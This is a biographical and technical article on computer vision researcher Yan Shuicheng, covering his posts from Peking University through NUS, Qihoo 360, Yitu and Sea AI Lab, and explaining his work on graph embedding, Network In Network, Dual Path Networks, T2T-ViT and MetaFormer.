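# Yan Shuicheng (颜水成): a career in computer vision and industrial AI research

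## From mathematics at Peking University to a vision laboratory in Singapore, 1995–2015

Yan Shuicheng (颜水成, in some Chinese sources 颜水城) is a researcher in computer vision, the field that builds programs to extract information from images and video. He trained in mathematics at Peking University, founded a research group at the National University of Singapore (NUS), and from 2015 held senior research posts at the technology companies Qihoo 360, Yitu, Sea and Kunlun Tech. His best-known paper, from 2013, helped bring into general use a small component of image-recognition networks called the 1×1 convolution. His degrees and posts, in order:

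- 1999 and 2004: bachelor's degree and doctorate, Peking University
- before the 2004 move to Hong Kong: Microsoft Research Asia
- 2004–2006: postdoctoral fellow, Chinese University of Hong Kong
- 2006–2007: Beckman Institute, University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign
- 2007: joins NUS; assistant professor by December 2008, associate professor by January 2015
- 2015: chief scientist of Qihoo 360 and head of its artificial intelligence institute
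- July 2019: chief technology officer of Yitu
- early 2020s: group chief scientist of Sea and director of Sea AI Lab
- 2023: head of 2050 Research, Kunlun Tech's long-term research institute
- 2026: Distinguished Professor (Practice), NUS

The 2015 date comes from a recruitment notice on the website of VALSE, a Chinese vision seminar, *奇虎360深度学习研究院招聘(颜水城老师团队)* (2015), and the 2019 date from YITU Technology's (2019) press release announcing his appointment. SIGGRAPH Asia's speaker biography, *Shuicheng Yan*, gives his titles at Sea, and the National University of Singapore (NUS) staff page, *YAN Shuicheng*, gives his current title. His posts sometimes overlapped. In 2015 the China Computer Federation's speaker biography, *颜水成*, listed him at both Qihoo 360 and NUS.

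### Beijing, Hong Kong and Illinois

Yan earned both his degrees in the applied mathematics department of Peking University's School of Mathematical Sciences, according to the author note in *Graph Embedding and Extensions*, by Yan, Xu and colleagues (2007). He then worked at Microsoft Research Asia before joining the Multimedia Laboratory (MMLab) of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, where he was a postdoctoral fellow from 2004 to 2006 and led a face recognition project, according to *Alumni*, MMLab's list of former members.

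The 2007 paper gives his address as the Beckman Institute at Urbana-Champaign, with an e-mail account at the Image Formation and Processing (IFP) Group, which the engineer Thomas Huang had founded there. The group still lists a "Shuicheng Simon Yan" among its people. Neither source gives dates or a job title, so his stay in Illinois can be dated only to between his departure from Hong Kong in 2006 and his arrival in Singapore in 2007.

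Yan kept writing papers with people he had met in these places. Dong Xu, the second author of the 2007 paper, was a research assistant in the Hong Kong laboratory in 2004 and 2005, and three of the other authors worked at Microsoft Research Asia. After moving to Singapore, Yan still published with Huang and with Xiaoou Tang, the director of the Hong Kong laboratory. Both men co-wrote a January 2009 paper with Yan, Wang, Fu and others.

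### Graph embedding

The main theoretical result of this period concerns dimensionality reduction. A face photograph of 64 by 64 pixels is a list of 4,096 numbers, and a program that compares faces works better and faster on a much shorter list that keeps the relevant information. By the early 2000s researchers had many methods for producing the shorter list, each with its own motivation. In *Graph Embedding* (2005) and a fuller journal paper in 2007, Yan, Xu and colleagues showed that many of these methods solve the same problem with different inputs.

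Treat each data point $x_i$ as a node in a graph. A matrix $W$ records how similar each pair of points is, and the method looks for a short representation $y_i$ of every point. In the simplest case each $y_i$ is a single number, and the method chooses them all at once:

$$y^* = \arg\min_{y^\top B y = d} \; \sum_{i \neq j} \|y_i - y_j\|^2 \, W_{ij}$$

If two points are similar, $W_{ij}$ is large, and putting them far apart greatly increases the quantity being minimized. The condition under the "min" fixes the scale, where $d$ is a constant and $B$ is a matrix that the designer chooses. Without this condition, the solution would put every point at zero.

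Suppose, for example, that two photographs show one person and have similarity 1, while a third shows somebody else and has similarity 0.1 to each of the first two. The squares of the three positions must add up to 1. Positions 0, 0 and 1 give a penalty of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, counting each pair once. Positions 0, 1 and 0, which separate the two photographs of the same person, give a penalty of 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. Putting all three points at the same non-zero position gives a penalty of 0, but the method discards this answer because it is useless.

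Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of $W$'s row sums, excluding $W$'s diagonal entries, and let $L = D - W$ be the graph's Laplacian. The sum above is then $y^\top L y$ up to a constant factor. The $y$ that minimizes it is an eigenvector of $Ly = \lambda By$, which standard linear algebra can find without a search.

This places only the points already in the graph. Placing a new photograph requires a rule. The simplest is a linear projection, $y_i = w^\top x_i$, and the method now solves for the direction $w$. Yan and colleagues also give a version for data that no linear projection separates well, and another that keeps an image as a grid of numbers instead of flattening it into a list as the others do.

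Principal component analysis (PCA), the oldest and most common of these methods, keeps the directions along which the data vary most. In the graph version, every pair of points is equally similar and $w$ has length 1, so the sum measures the variance along $w$. Minimising the sum gives the direction of least variance, which is the kind PCA removes.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) uses labels, such as whose face each photograph shows, to find directions along which each class is compact and the classes lie far apart. $W_{ij}$ is $1/n_c$ when points $i$ and $j$ both belong to class $c$, which has $n_c$ members, and 0 otherwise. The matrix $B$, which previously only fixed the scale, now comes from a second graph, the "penalty graph", which records the similarities that the result should not preserve. For LDA, the penalty graph is the PCA graph, which joins every pair of points.

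The penalty graph separates the framework from its nearest predecessors. Matthew Brand had used the term "graph embedding" in 2003 for a problem of the same form, but with $B$ fixed, and that version cannot express LDA. Another group had unified several unsupervised methods in 2004 but left out supervised ones. Yan and colleagues also correct a 2005 paper, co-written by Yan, that had tried to explain PCA and LDA as special cases of a method called locality preserving projections. They call that explanation incomplete.

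The paper also uses the general formula to derive a new method, Marginal Fisher Analysis (MFA), which addresses two known weaknesses of LDA. LDA yields fewer directions than there are classes, so a database of 40 people allows at most 39, and it is optimal only when each class forms a roughly Gaussian cloud. MFA keeps the formula but changes both graphs. The first graph connects each point only to its $k_1$ nearest neighbours of the same class. The penalty graph connects, for each class, the $k_2$ closest pairs of one member and one non-member. The method therefore pulls close neighbours of the same class together and pushes apart pairs on the border between classes, where mistakes happen, without assuming anything about the shape of the clouds.

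Yan and his co-authors tested MFA on three databases of faces, with 295, 68 and 40 people. On the two where they compared it directly with Fisherface, the standard combination of PCA and LDA, MFA consistently did better. When they also tuned the PCA step for both methods, MFA did better in most cases. The results probably overstate MFA's advantage somewhat, because they tried a range of values for $k_1$ and $k_2$ and kept those that worked best, while LDA has no such parameters to tune. They acknowledged that how to set these parameters was still an open problem.

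The framework seems to have mattered more than the algorithm. *Local Tangent Space Discriminant Analysis*, a later paper by other researchers, uses graph embedding to organise its whole review of earlier methods. In its *University Awards* profile, the National University of Singapore credits Yan with "bridging manifold learning and subspace learning", that is, connecting methods that follow curved surfaces in the data to methods that project onto flat ones.

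### The group in Singapore

According to YITU Technology's press release, Yan joined NUS three years after his doctorate, which makes it 2007. This is consistent with his Illinois address in January 2007 and with a December 2008 paper that lists him as an assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering. YITU also says that he established a laboratory and obtained tenure, but dates neither. He was already leading the Learning and Vision group, which YITU calls the Machine Learning and Vision Lab, as an assistant professor, so he founded it before his promotion. If tenure came with the rank of associate professor, as it usually does, he received it between January 2009 and January 2015.

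The first papers from Singapore continued the work on faces. *Regression From Uncertain Labels and Its Applications to Soft Biometrics* (Yan, 2008) addressed the disagreement between people who judge somebody's age or head angle from a photograph. Thirteen observers had labelled the head angles. Yan and his co-authors trained their model on an interval for each angle, as wide as the standard deviation of the observers' answers, instead of a single "true" value. The average error was 24.7 degrees, compared with 27.1 for a quadratic model and 33.2 for a multilayer perceptron, a small neural network.

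Yan presented the group in an online talk in January 2015, VALSE's *20150107-01 颜水城* (2015). By then, its two lines of machine learning research were deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) and robust learning. Its applications were the analysis of objects and people, and fashion search. The university's profile also lists captions for deaf viewers that change with the video, the reassembly of shredded photographs, and advertising screens that adapt to whoever stands in front of them.

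Yan's teams also won prizes between 2010 and 2014 in two annual competitions in recognising and locating objects in images, PASCAL VOC (2005–2012) and the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC, 2010–2017). In the classification task, a program identifies the kinds of object in a photograph, and in detection it also draws a box around each one. PASCAL VOC also included segmentation, in which the program labels every pixel. VOC had 20 kinds of object in its later years, and ILSVRC had 1,000 for classification. Between 2010 and 2014, convolutional networks displaced nearly every other approach to such tasks.

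### Network In Network

A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position of an image. At position $(i, j)$ a filter takes the patch of numbers $x_{i,j}$ around that point, multiplies each by a weight, adds up, and replaces a negative total by zero:

$$f_{i,j,k} = \max(w_k^\top x_{i,j},\, 0)$$

The index $k$ identifies the filter. Each filter produces a map of responses, called a channel, and the next layer applies its filters to the stack of channels. Training sets the weights.

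Lin, Chen and Yan began *Network In Network* (2013) by criticising this formula. A weighted sum draws a flat boundary, and only patches on one side count as the pattern. But the many appearances of a single thing, such as an ear seen from different angles, rarely all fall on the same side. An ordinary network therefore learns several filters for the same thing, and the next layer has to handle all their combinations. The maxout network, a rival design from the same year, takes the largest of several weighted sums. This lets it enclose a region, but only a convex one, without dents.

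"Network In Network" replaced the filter with a small neural network. Yan and his colleagues used a multilayer perceptron, the kind of model that had come last in the 2008 test on head angles, because it can in principle approximate any function and can be trained by the same method as a convolutional network. It slides over the image as a filter does. At each patch, it computes a set of weighted sums and sets any negative results to zero, then does the same to the resulting numbers, layer by layer. In the experiments, each small network had three layers, and three of these blocks were stacked.

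Only the first of the three steps combines neighbouring pixels. The other two mix the channels at each position, using the same weights everywhere, which is equivalent to a convolution with a filter one pixel wide. With 100 input channels and 50 output channels, this 1×1 convolution has 5,000 weights, which the network applies separately at each position. The paper describes this equivalence in two sentences to help readers understand the structure.

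Lin and colleagues cite a face detector from 1995 and a more recent model that had both already slid a network over an image, each for one specific problem and with a single sliding layer. They extended the idea by stacking the sliding networks and using them for features at every level.

The paper's second proposal was to replace the "fully connected" layers usually placed at the end of the network. In these layers every output depends on every input, so they hold many weights and tend to fit the training images too closely. Lin and colleagues instead made the last block produce one map per category, averaged each map into a single score, and turned the scores into probabilities. They called this global average pooling. For ten categories and maps of 8 by 8 positions, a fully connected layer would need 6,400 weights, whereas averaging needs none. Global average pooling also makes the maps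 easier to interpret. In the trained network, the "car" map responds most strongly roughly where the car is, although the training data did not include object positions.

The main tests used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each contain 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, divided into 10 and 100 classes respectively. Of the other two datasets, SVHN contains digits from house numbers and MNIST contains handwritten digits. "Augmentation" means adding shifted and mirrored copies of the training images.

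| Test set | Network In Network, error | Best other result in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.41% | 11.68% |
| CIFAR-10, with augmentation | 8.81% | 9.32% |
| CIFAR-100 | 35.68% | 36.85% |
| SVHN | 2.35% | 1.94% |
| MNIST | 0.47% | 0.45% |

The CIFAR results were the best yet. According to the paper's conclusion, so were the house-number results, but its own figures do not support this. The abstract more cautiously calls the house-number performance "reasonable".

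The new network had an error of 10.88% on CIFAR-10 when it ended in ordinary fully connected layers and was trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training to prevent memorising. The maxout network, with the same number of maps per block, had an error of 11.68%. The small networks therefore seem to account for about 0.8 of a percentage point of the improvement, and the averaging for the remaining 0.47. However, the small networks can also be seen as 1×1 convolutions that turn a three-layer model into a nine-layer one, and the experiments do not separate the benefit of a better local filter from that of greater depth.

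How well global average pooling worked depended on the rest of the network. In a conventional convolutional network, it gave an error of 16.46%, lower than fully connected layers alone (17.56%) but higher than fully connected layers with dropout (15.99%). *Network In Network* suggests that simple filters are too weak to produce a usable map for each category. The survey *Recent Advances in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) instead stresses that the method needs fewer weights, which reduces memorising and computation.

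*Batch-normalized Maxout Network in Network* (2015) combined Network in Network with maxout, a competing design, and lowered the CIFAR-10 error without data augmentation to 7.85%, below Network in Network's earlier record.

### What later networks made of it

In the 2013 paper, Lin and colleagues used the 1×1 convolution to make each layer more expressive. It has remained in use since those scores were surpassed, mostly to reduce the computation networks need, which was not its purpose in the paper.

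Consider a layer of 3×3 filters that takes in 256 channels and puts out 256. Each filter has 3 × 3 × 256 weights and there are 256 filters, which makes 589,824 weights, leaving aside the constant terms. Now let a 1×1 convolution first squeeze the 256 channels into 64, run the 3×3 filters on those, and let a second 1×1 convolution expand the result back to 256:

| Step | Weights |
|---|---|
| 1×1, 256 to 64 channels | 16,384 |
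| 3×3, 64 to 64 channels | 36,864 |
| 1×1, 64 to 256 channels | 16,384 |
| Total | 69,632 |

The input and output have the same size as before, but the block has less than an eighth of the weights. The number of multiplications at each position falls by the same factor, since the network uses every weight once per position. However, the input must be compressed into 64 channels before it reaches the 3×3 filters, which is why the block is called a "bottleneck".

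GoogLeNet, the Google network that won the ImageNet classification task in 2014, took the 1×1 convolution from *Network In Network* and placed it before its computationally intensive 3×3 and 5×5 filters to reduce the number of channels they had to process. GoogLeNet added a module that applies filters of several sizes to the same input in parallel and joins their outputs into one stack. Without the reduction in channels, the amount of computation would have grown too fast for a network of 22 layers.

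ResNet, which won in 2015, used the three-step bottleneck in its deeper versions, whose first stage has the same sizes as the example. ResNet's own contribution was the shortcut, which adds each block's input to its output so that the block has to learn only the difference between the two. This made it possible to train a network of 152 layers. Until then, simply stacking more layers had made the results worse. Kaiming He, ResNet's first author, did his doctorate in the Hong Kong laboratory where Yan had been a postdoctoral fellow, arriving a year after Yan left.

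The core idea of *Network In Network*, the 2013 paper by Yan's team, was the small network inside the filter. When YITU Technology hired Yan in 2019, it instead called the 1×1 convolution the paper's "core idea" and named GoogLeNet and ResNet as successors. Both networks did build on the paper, but YITU's description reflects the later use of 1×1 convolutions, which GoogLeNet's designers employed to save weights. The two networks made fewer changes to global average pooling. They average their last maps as *Network In Network* does, then add a single fully connected layer to produce the 1,000 scores.

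## Chief scientist at Qihoo 360 and chief technology officer at Yitu, 2015–2020

Yan told a conference panel in Beijing in May 2017 that he had moved from academia to industry at the end of 2015 (transcript in 活动家, *2017GAITC唇枪舌战*, 2017). A job advertisement that VALSE carried on 6 November 2015 already listed him as head of the new 360 Artificial Intelligence Institute, so he had probably started by then. He was also Qihoo 360's chief scientist in 2015, according to CCF, and by the time of the panel he was a vice president as well.

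Qihoo 360 is a Beijing internet security company, founded in 2005, that makes antivirus programs, a web browser and a mobile app store. It began giving away its security software in 2006 and, by its own count, had more than 400 million active users in China, according to *ZHOU Hongyi周鸿祎* (2015), the Boao Forum's profile of its chief executive. When Yan arrived, the company was expanding into devices. The advertisement lists a watch for tracking children, a home camera and a dashboard camera, and says the institute was to build deep learning technology for all of them.

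Yan kept his affiliation with NUS. The advertisement promised recruits close links with his research group there, and a paper of July 2017 lists him under both the company and the university. It is less clear how much of the work in Singapore he still did, and it is unknown whether he was on leave from the university. His colleague Jiashi Feng led the Learning and Vision group while an assistant professor at NUS, according to the University of Hong Kong's data science institute, which gives no dates.

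### What the institute built

The institute's face analysis software is its best-described product. Yan demonstrated it to a reporter from RSIP Vision's *Daily CVPR* at the 2016 CVPR conference. The program marks key points on a face and tracks them as the person talks or turns, even when only a quarter of the face is visible. An app can then slim the face, enlarge the eyes or lay a mask over it. The program also estimates age, and its estimate for the reporter was two years too low.

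In July 2017 the institute's deputy head, Ping Tan, described where 360 used such technology, in Huanqiu's *360AI研究院谭平:能落地的才是真正的人工智能* (2017). The children's watch recognised faces. The dashboard camera estimated the distance to the car ahead, detected lane drift and warned of collisions. Tan also named the home camera, a children's robot and the photo app Huajiao Camera. The company said its face recognition was called more than 100 million times a day.

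There is less evidence that the institute worked on the robot vacuum cleaner. Tan's biography at HKU IDS says he helped launch it while at the institute from 2016 to 2018. Huanqiu's technology channel reported that the machine maps rooms and steers around furniture, and that one of the company's home cameras can turn to follow movement. It credited both to 360 and did not mention the institute.

According to an undated IT World Canada biography, Yan was responsible for commercialising 360's "content product lines" and smart hardware. Huajiao Camera is the only product named that might belong to the content lines. Tan still described better advertising and recommendations as plans.

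The institute's parent company was mainly a security business, and at the 2017 panel a student asked Yan about its security work. He said 360 had long had an engine that distinguished viruses from harmless files, and that since 2015 it had also used deep learning to identify which protocol and application had produced a stream of network data.

The panel mainly discussed whether big data and deep learning could lead to general AI. Yan was sceptical of pursuing it in industry. He found the goal of "strong AI" still unclear, and thought companies should concentrate on narrow systems for particular uses and leave the rest to universities until they had some visible success. His reasons were partly commercial. He argued that a company needs an application that people value and use often, and that frequent use also yields the data deep learning needs. He did not expect deep learning alone to solve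 every problem, and pointed to Go programs, which combine neural networks with a search through possible moves. He looked for the next advance in systems that learn from sight, sound and touch together, like the robot in the film *Chappie*.

### Dual Path Networks

The main published result of these years combined two ways of connecting the layers of a convolutional network. ResNet uses shortcuts through which each block of layers adds its output to a running total. DenseNet, a design from 2016, instead appends each block's output to a growing stack of channels, and every later block takes the whole stack as input.

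Chen, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Dual Path Networks*, began by showing how closely the two are related. Let $z_j$ be the output of block $j$, with $z_0$ the network's input. In both designs, block $k$ adds up what it reads from everything before it and then processes the sum:

$$z_k = G_k\big(R_{k,0}(z_0) + R_{k,1}(z_1) + \dots + R_{k,k-1}(z_{k-1})\big)$$

Here $R_{k,j}$ is the 1×1 convolution that block $k$ applies to the output of block $j$, and $G_k$ is the rest of block $k$. In DenseNet, every pair of blocks has its own $R_{k,j}$, so block 10 can use features from block 3 that block 9 does not use.

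Now suppose that all later blocks read block $j$ in the same way, so that $R_{k,j}$ is the same function $R_j$ for every $k$. Computing $R_j(z_j)$ again for each later block would be a waste. The network can compute it once and keep a total, $s_k$:

$$s_k = s_{k-1} + R_{k-1}(z_{k-1})$$

This is ResNet's shortcut. A ResNet is thus a DenseNet whose blocks share their connections.

The sharing explains the strengths and weaknesses of each network. ResNet reuses features, the patterns its filters have learned to detect, and does little repeated extraction of the same feature. But its later blocks cannot extract new features from early outputs. DenseNet's blocks can, though different blocks may extract the same feature many times, and the number of weights rises with the square of the depth because the stack keeps growing.

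A Dual Path Network (DPN) runs both connections side by side. Each block is a bottleneck of the kind ResNet uses, and the network splits its output in two. In the first stage of the DPN-92 version, the network adds 256 channels to the running total and appends 16 to the stack. The next block takes both as input. Chen and colleagues kept the path that appends channels thin to save memory. In *Dual Path Network and Its Applications* (2017), their slides for the ImageNet workshop, they compared the design to a company that trains its senior staff and also hires newcomers.

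DPN's strongest competitor with similar computing requirements was ResNeXt, a ResNet that divides the channels of its 3×3 step into groups. DPN also uses this grouped step. The table gives results for classifying 224×224-pixel images into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. "Top-1 error" is the share of images for which the network's top prediction is wrong.

| Network | Size | Multiply-adds per image | Top-1 error |
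|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 111 MB | 7.7 billion | 22.2% |
| ResNeXt-101, smaller | 170 MB | 8.0 billion | 21.2% |
| DPN-92 | 145 MB | 6.5 billion | 20.7% |
| ResNeXt-101, larger | 320 MB | 15.5 billion | 20.4% |
| DPN-98 | 236 MB | 11.7 billion | 20.2% |
| DPN-131 | 304 MB | 16.0 billion | 19.9% |

The gain is mostly in efficiency. DPN-98 is only 0.2 percentage points more accurate than the larger ResNeXt, but it needs about a quarter fewer weights and calculations and trained 15% faster. The deepest version, DPN-131, had an error of 18.62% on larger images, against 18.71% for the Very Deep PolyNet, until then the most accurate single network. The difference is about 45 photographs in a test set of 50,000. DPN-131 also trained about twice as fast as the PolyNet.

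The advantage was larger when the task was to locate objects as well as classify them. On the PASCAL VOC 2007 detection test, DPN-92 scored 82.5%, compared with 80.1% for the smaller ResNeXt and 76.4% for ResNet-101, with the rest of the detector unchanged. It is hard to say how much of this comes from the second path, because the networks also differ in depth and width, and Chen and colleagues did not test the second path on its own.

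### The 2017 ImageNet competition

A joint team from NUS and Qihoo 360 entered these networks in the last ImageNet competition. Park, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017*, the organisers' summary, list seven members from NUS and two from the company, Jian Dong and Yan, on the team for classification and localisation. In localisation, a program has five guesses at the main object in a photograph and must also draw a box around it. These are the results for entries that used only the training data supplied:

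| Task | NUS–Qihoo result | Place | Nearest rival or winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation | 6.23% error | 1st | 6.50% (2nd) |
| Classification | 2.74% error | 3rd | 2.25% (1st) |
| Detection | 65.7% average precision | 2nd | 73.2% (1st) |
| Detection in video, with the University of Illinois | 75.8% average precision | 2nd | 81.7% (1st) |

The team won localisation because it placed boxes more accurately. Its entry named the wrong object in 3.41% of images, compared with 2.48% for the runner-up, according to the full ImageNet results. The entry combined predictions from four DPNs and several older networks to choose the label, and used three DPNs to place the boxes, so the win is only indirect evidence for the DPN design.

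The team also came first in localisation with extra training data, with an error of 6.19%, though only one other team competed. Staff at Qihoo 360 helped collect and label the additional photographs. In the slides, the team also thanked Min Lin and Qiang Chen, Yan's two co-authors on *Network In Network*, who by then worked at the company.

No reliable date has been found for Yan's departure from Qihoo 360. The July 2017 competition is the last dated evidence of him there. IT World Canada's biography mentions that result, so he stayed at least somewhat longer. YITU Technology wrote only that he had held the post before joining the company.

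### Yitu

Yitu announced his appointment as chief technology officer on 30 July 2019. The Shanghai company, founded in 2012, was best known for face recognition, and police forces across China used its software to identify people and vehicles.

According to the announcement, he was to strengthen the company's basic theory and algorithms, support its commercial products, and bring its combined hardware and software to more customers at lower cost. The hardware refers to Yitu's own chip, Questcore, a processor for analysing images in data centres. Yitu had released it in May 2019 and presented it as the start of designing algorithms and chips together. Yan joined after the release, and the announcement does not mention any work by him on the chip.

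About ten weeks later, in October 2019, the US Commerce Department put Yitu on its Entity List, along with other Chinese companies and government bodies. The department alleged that they were involved in human rights abuses against Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Exporters need a licence to supply a listed company with specified American goods and technology, but Americans may still buy from it. No reliable text of Yitu's response has been found, nor any comment from Yan. There is also no evidence that he had a role in the alleged conduct.

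### Tokens-to-Token ViT

The best-documented research connected with Yan's time at Yitu appeared in January 2021 and concerned the transformer, a neural network that updates each piece of its input using weighted information from the others. In 2020 Google researchers had applied transformers to photographs with the Vision Transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and treats each square as one piece, or "token". ViT did very well after training on a private Google collection of about 300 million images, but when trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million, it did worse than a ResNet of similar size.

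In *Tokens-to-Token ViT*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2021) suspected two causes. First, cutting the image into separate squares breaks up edges and lines, so the network needs many more examples to learn them. Second, many of ViT's channels held only zeros, which suggested that its layers were too wide.

Their remedy for the first problem was to make the tokens gradually, from overlapping patches. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels:

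1. The network cuts the image into patches of 7 by 7 pixels, each starting four pixels after the last, so that neighbours overlap by three. This gives a grid of 56 by 56 tokens.
2. A transformer layer updates the tokens, and the network puts them back in their places on the grid.
3. It joins each token with its neighbours in overlapping windows of 3 by 3, moving two places at a time. Nine tokens become one longer token, and the grid shrinks to 28 by 28.
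4. Repeating steps 2 and 3 leaves 14 by 14, or 196 tokens, as many as ViT starts with.

An edge that crosses the border of one patch now also falls inside another, and each final token carries information about its surroundings. The early grids contain many tokens, and comparing them all takes a lot of computation, so these layers use only 64 channels. To address the second problem, Yuan and colleagues made the main part of the network deeper and narrower, with 14 layers of 384 channels instead of the small ViT's 8 layers of 768.

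All the networks in the next table were trained only on ImageNet. DeiT, a rival method, kept ViT's simple square image patches and improved the training. Its "distilled" version also learned from the predictions of a convolutional network.

| Network | Weights | Multiply-adds per image | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, small | 48.6 million | 10.1 billion | 78.1% |
| ResNet50 | 25.5 million | 4.3 billion | 79.1% |
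| DeiT, small | 22.1 million | 4.6 billion | 79.9% |
| DeiT, small, distilled | 22.1 million | 4.7 billion | 81.2% |
| T2T-ViT-14 | 21.5 million | 4.8 billion | 81.5% |

The ResNet figure is for a ResNet retrained with the same modern training methods as the transformers. The originally published accuracy was 76.2%, which would more than double the new network's lead.

Both changes improved accuracy. Without the gradual merging, it fell from 81.5% to 79.5%, and a wide, shallow version of about the same size reached 78.8%. Replacing the merging steps with three ordinary convolution layers gave 80.8%. Most of the benefit of merging therefore came from processing neighbouring pixels together early on, which convolutional networks had always done.

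Other researchers soon passed these scores. By April 2021, *All Tokens Matter* (2021) had reported 84.4% with 26 million weights, using a training method that gives every token its own label. Better training also removed much of ViT's need for data, so the way it split images was only part of the problem. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) cites work in which a tuned recipe, with more varied copies of the training images, cut the amount of data needed about tenfold.

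Two of the paper's authors did the work as interns at Yitu, which published the code. Yunpeng Chen, the first author of *Dual Path Networks*, listed Yitu as his affiliation, while Yan listed only NUS and gave a private e-mail account. Yan may have left Yitu by January 2021, but no reliable date for his departure has been found.

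## Sea AI Lab, Skywork AI and the return to NUS, 2021–2026

Yan next became group chief scientist of Sea, a Singapore internet company founded in 2009, and director of its research laboratory, Sea AI Lab. Sea runs the games publisher Garena, the shopping site Shopee and the payments business SeaMoney. The exact date of his appointment is unknown, but it was probably in 2021, after the January paper on Tokens-to-Token ViT, which does not mention Sea. Sea AI Lab's *About Us* page already names him as head but lists his years as a "highly cited researcher" only up to 2020, so it was probably written before the 2021 list came out.

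The lab's stated purpose was to develop long-term technology for Sea's existing and new businesses and to attract researchers. By January 2026, after Yan had left, the lab's *Advancing AI across diverse frontiers* listed its fields as quantum chemistry, AI systems, trustworthy AI, generative AI and language models. That list is weak evidence of what the lab studied under him, but the lab still offered the code for PoolFormer, an image recognition network that Yan and his colleagues had published in 2021.

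### MetaFormer

Each transformer block has two halves. The first passes information between tokens, and the second processes each token separately. In an ordinary transformer, the first half is attention, which weights information from the other tokens. In *MetaFormer Is Actually What You Need for Vision*, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2021) suspected that the transformer's success came mostly from the rest of the block, whereas most researchers credited attention and many tried to improve it. Yan was one of the two corresponding authors, and Weihao Yu, the first author, did the work as an intern at the lab.

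They used the name MetaFormer for a transformer block in which the designer is free to choose the first half, the "token mixer". If $X$ is a table with one row of numbers per token, the block computes

$$Y = X + \text{TokenMixer}(\text{Norm}(X))$$
$$Z = Y + \sigma(\text{Norm}(Y)\,W_1)\,W_2$$

Norm rescales the numbers to a standard range, $\sigma$ suppresses negative values, and training sets the weights $W_1$ and $W_2$. Both lines add their input back in, as ResNet's shortcut does. The second line mixes channels only within each position, like the 1×1 convolutions of *Network In Network*.

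As a test, Yu and his co-authors chose pooling, a very crude mixer with no weights to learn. It averages the 3 by 3 square around each token, then subtracts the token itself because the shortcut will add it back. Ignoring normalisation, if a token is 4 and its square averages 3, the mixer returns −1 and the shortcut brings the sum to 3.

PoolFormer, the resulting network, shrinks its grid of tokens from 56 by 56 to 7 by 7 over four stages, as convolutional networks do. The next table compares it with other networks trained only on ImageNet. ResMLP mixes tokens with a learned matrix that is the same for every image.

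| Network | Token mixer | Weights | Multiply-adds per image | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResMLP-S24 | learned matrix | 30 million | 6.0 billion | 79.4% |
| DeiT, small | attention | 22 million | 4.6 billion | 79.8% |
| PoolFormer-S24 | averaging | 21 million | 3.4 billion | 80.3% |
| ResMLP-B24 | learned matrix | 116 million | 23.0 billion | 81.0% |
| DeiT, base | attention | 86 million | 17.5 billion | 81.8% |
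| PoolFormer-M36 | averaging | 56 million | 8.8 billion | 82.1% |

PoolFormer-M36 did slightly better than the larger DeiT while using half the computation. However, DeiT was not the best transformer available. The comparison omits Yan's own T2T-ViT-14, which was 1.2 points more accurate than PoolFormer-S24 with about as many weights, though it needed about 40% more computation.

The more informative experiments changed one part of the smallest PoolFormer at a time:

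| Version of PoolFormer-S12 | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 77.2% |
| No token mixer | 74.3% |
| Fixed random mixing of all tokens | 75.8% |
| Small learned filters, one per channel | 78.1% |
| Attention in the last two of the four stages | 81.0% |
| No normalisation | 46.1% |
| No second half | 5.7% |
| No shortcuts | 0.1% |

Removing the token mixer lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points, while removing the parts around it ruined the network. This is the best evidence for the claim in the paper's title, but two things weaken it. The second half of each block holds about four fifths of the weights, so a network without it is also far smaller. And the version without a token mixer still mixes tokens a little, because the layers that shrink the grid between stages are overlapping convolutions. These layers alone make each position in the last stage depend on a square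 of 63 by 63 pixels.

Adding attention, however, improved accuracy more than enlarging the network did. With attention in its last two stages, the small network had 16.5 million weights and reached 81.0%, while PoolFormer-S24, which was larger and slower, reached only 80.3%. Yu and colleagues themselves wrote that the token mixer still matters and that their point was that it need not be attention, which is a much weaker claim than the paper's title.

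### Later tests of the claim

The same team, with some changes, went further in Yu, Si and colleagues (2022), in *MetaFormer Baselines for Vision*. These are their results for networks with 56 or 57 million weights:

| Token mixer | Multiply-adds per image | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 billion | 80.0% |
| Random, in the last two stages | 9.0 billion | 81.2% |
| Averaging | 8.8 billion | 82.2% |
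| Convolution | 12.8 billion | 84.5% |
| Convolution, then attention | 13.2 billion | 85.2% |

A larger version of the last network reached 85.5%, the highest accuracy at the time for a network trained on ImageNet alone at the standard image size. Some of its lead over other teams' networks came from StarReLU, a new activation function that squares positive values and sets negative ones to zero, then rescales and shifts the result. Replacing StarReLU with the usual ReLU lowered a small version's accuracy from 83.6% to 82.9%.

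In this table, the block and its surroundings bring a network to 80% accuracy, and the choice of mixer accounts for most of the next five points, although the two best networks also use about 50% more computation. The 80% is itself partly due to the convolutions that shrink the grid. Yu and his co-authors also removed the mixer from a transformer laid out like the original ViT, which keeps one grid size throughout, and its accuracy fell from 79.8% to 68.2%. Adding a few overlapping convolutions at the input raised it to 75.4%. They took these figures as a sign that the block works well even in this layout, but the loss of more than 11 points shows how much mixing matters without those convolutions.

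Hu, Shi and colleagues (2022) tested the claim independently in *Demystify Transformers & Convolutions in Modern Image Deep Networks* by putting five mixers into the same network. Attention restricted to small windows, taken from an older network called HaloNet, rose from 80.5% to 83.0% when they moved it from a ResNet-style block to a transformer block. That supports the MetaFormer argument. But the convolution from ConvNeXt, a modernised ResNet, scored 82.2% in both its own block and the transformer block, so the HaloNet attention was still 0.8 points ahead when both mixers used the transformer block.

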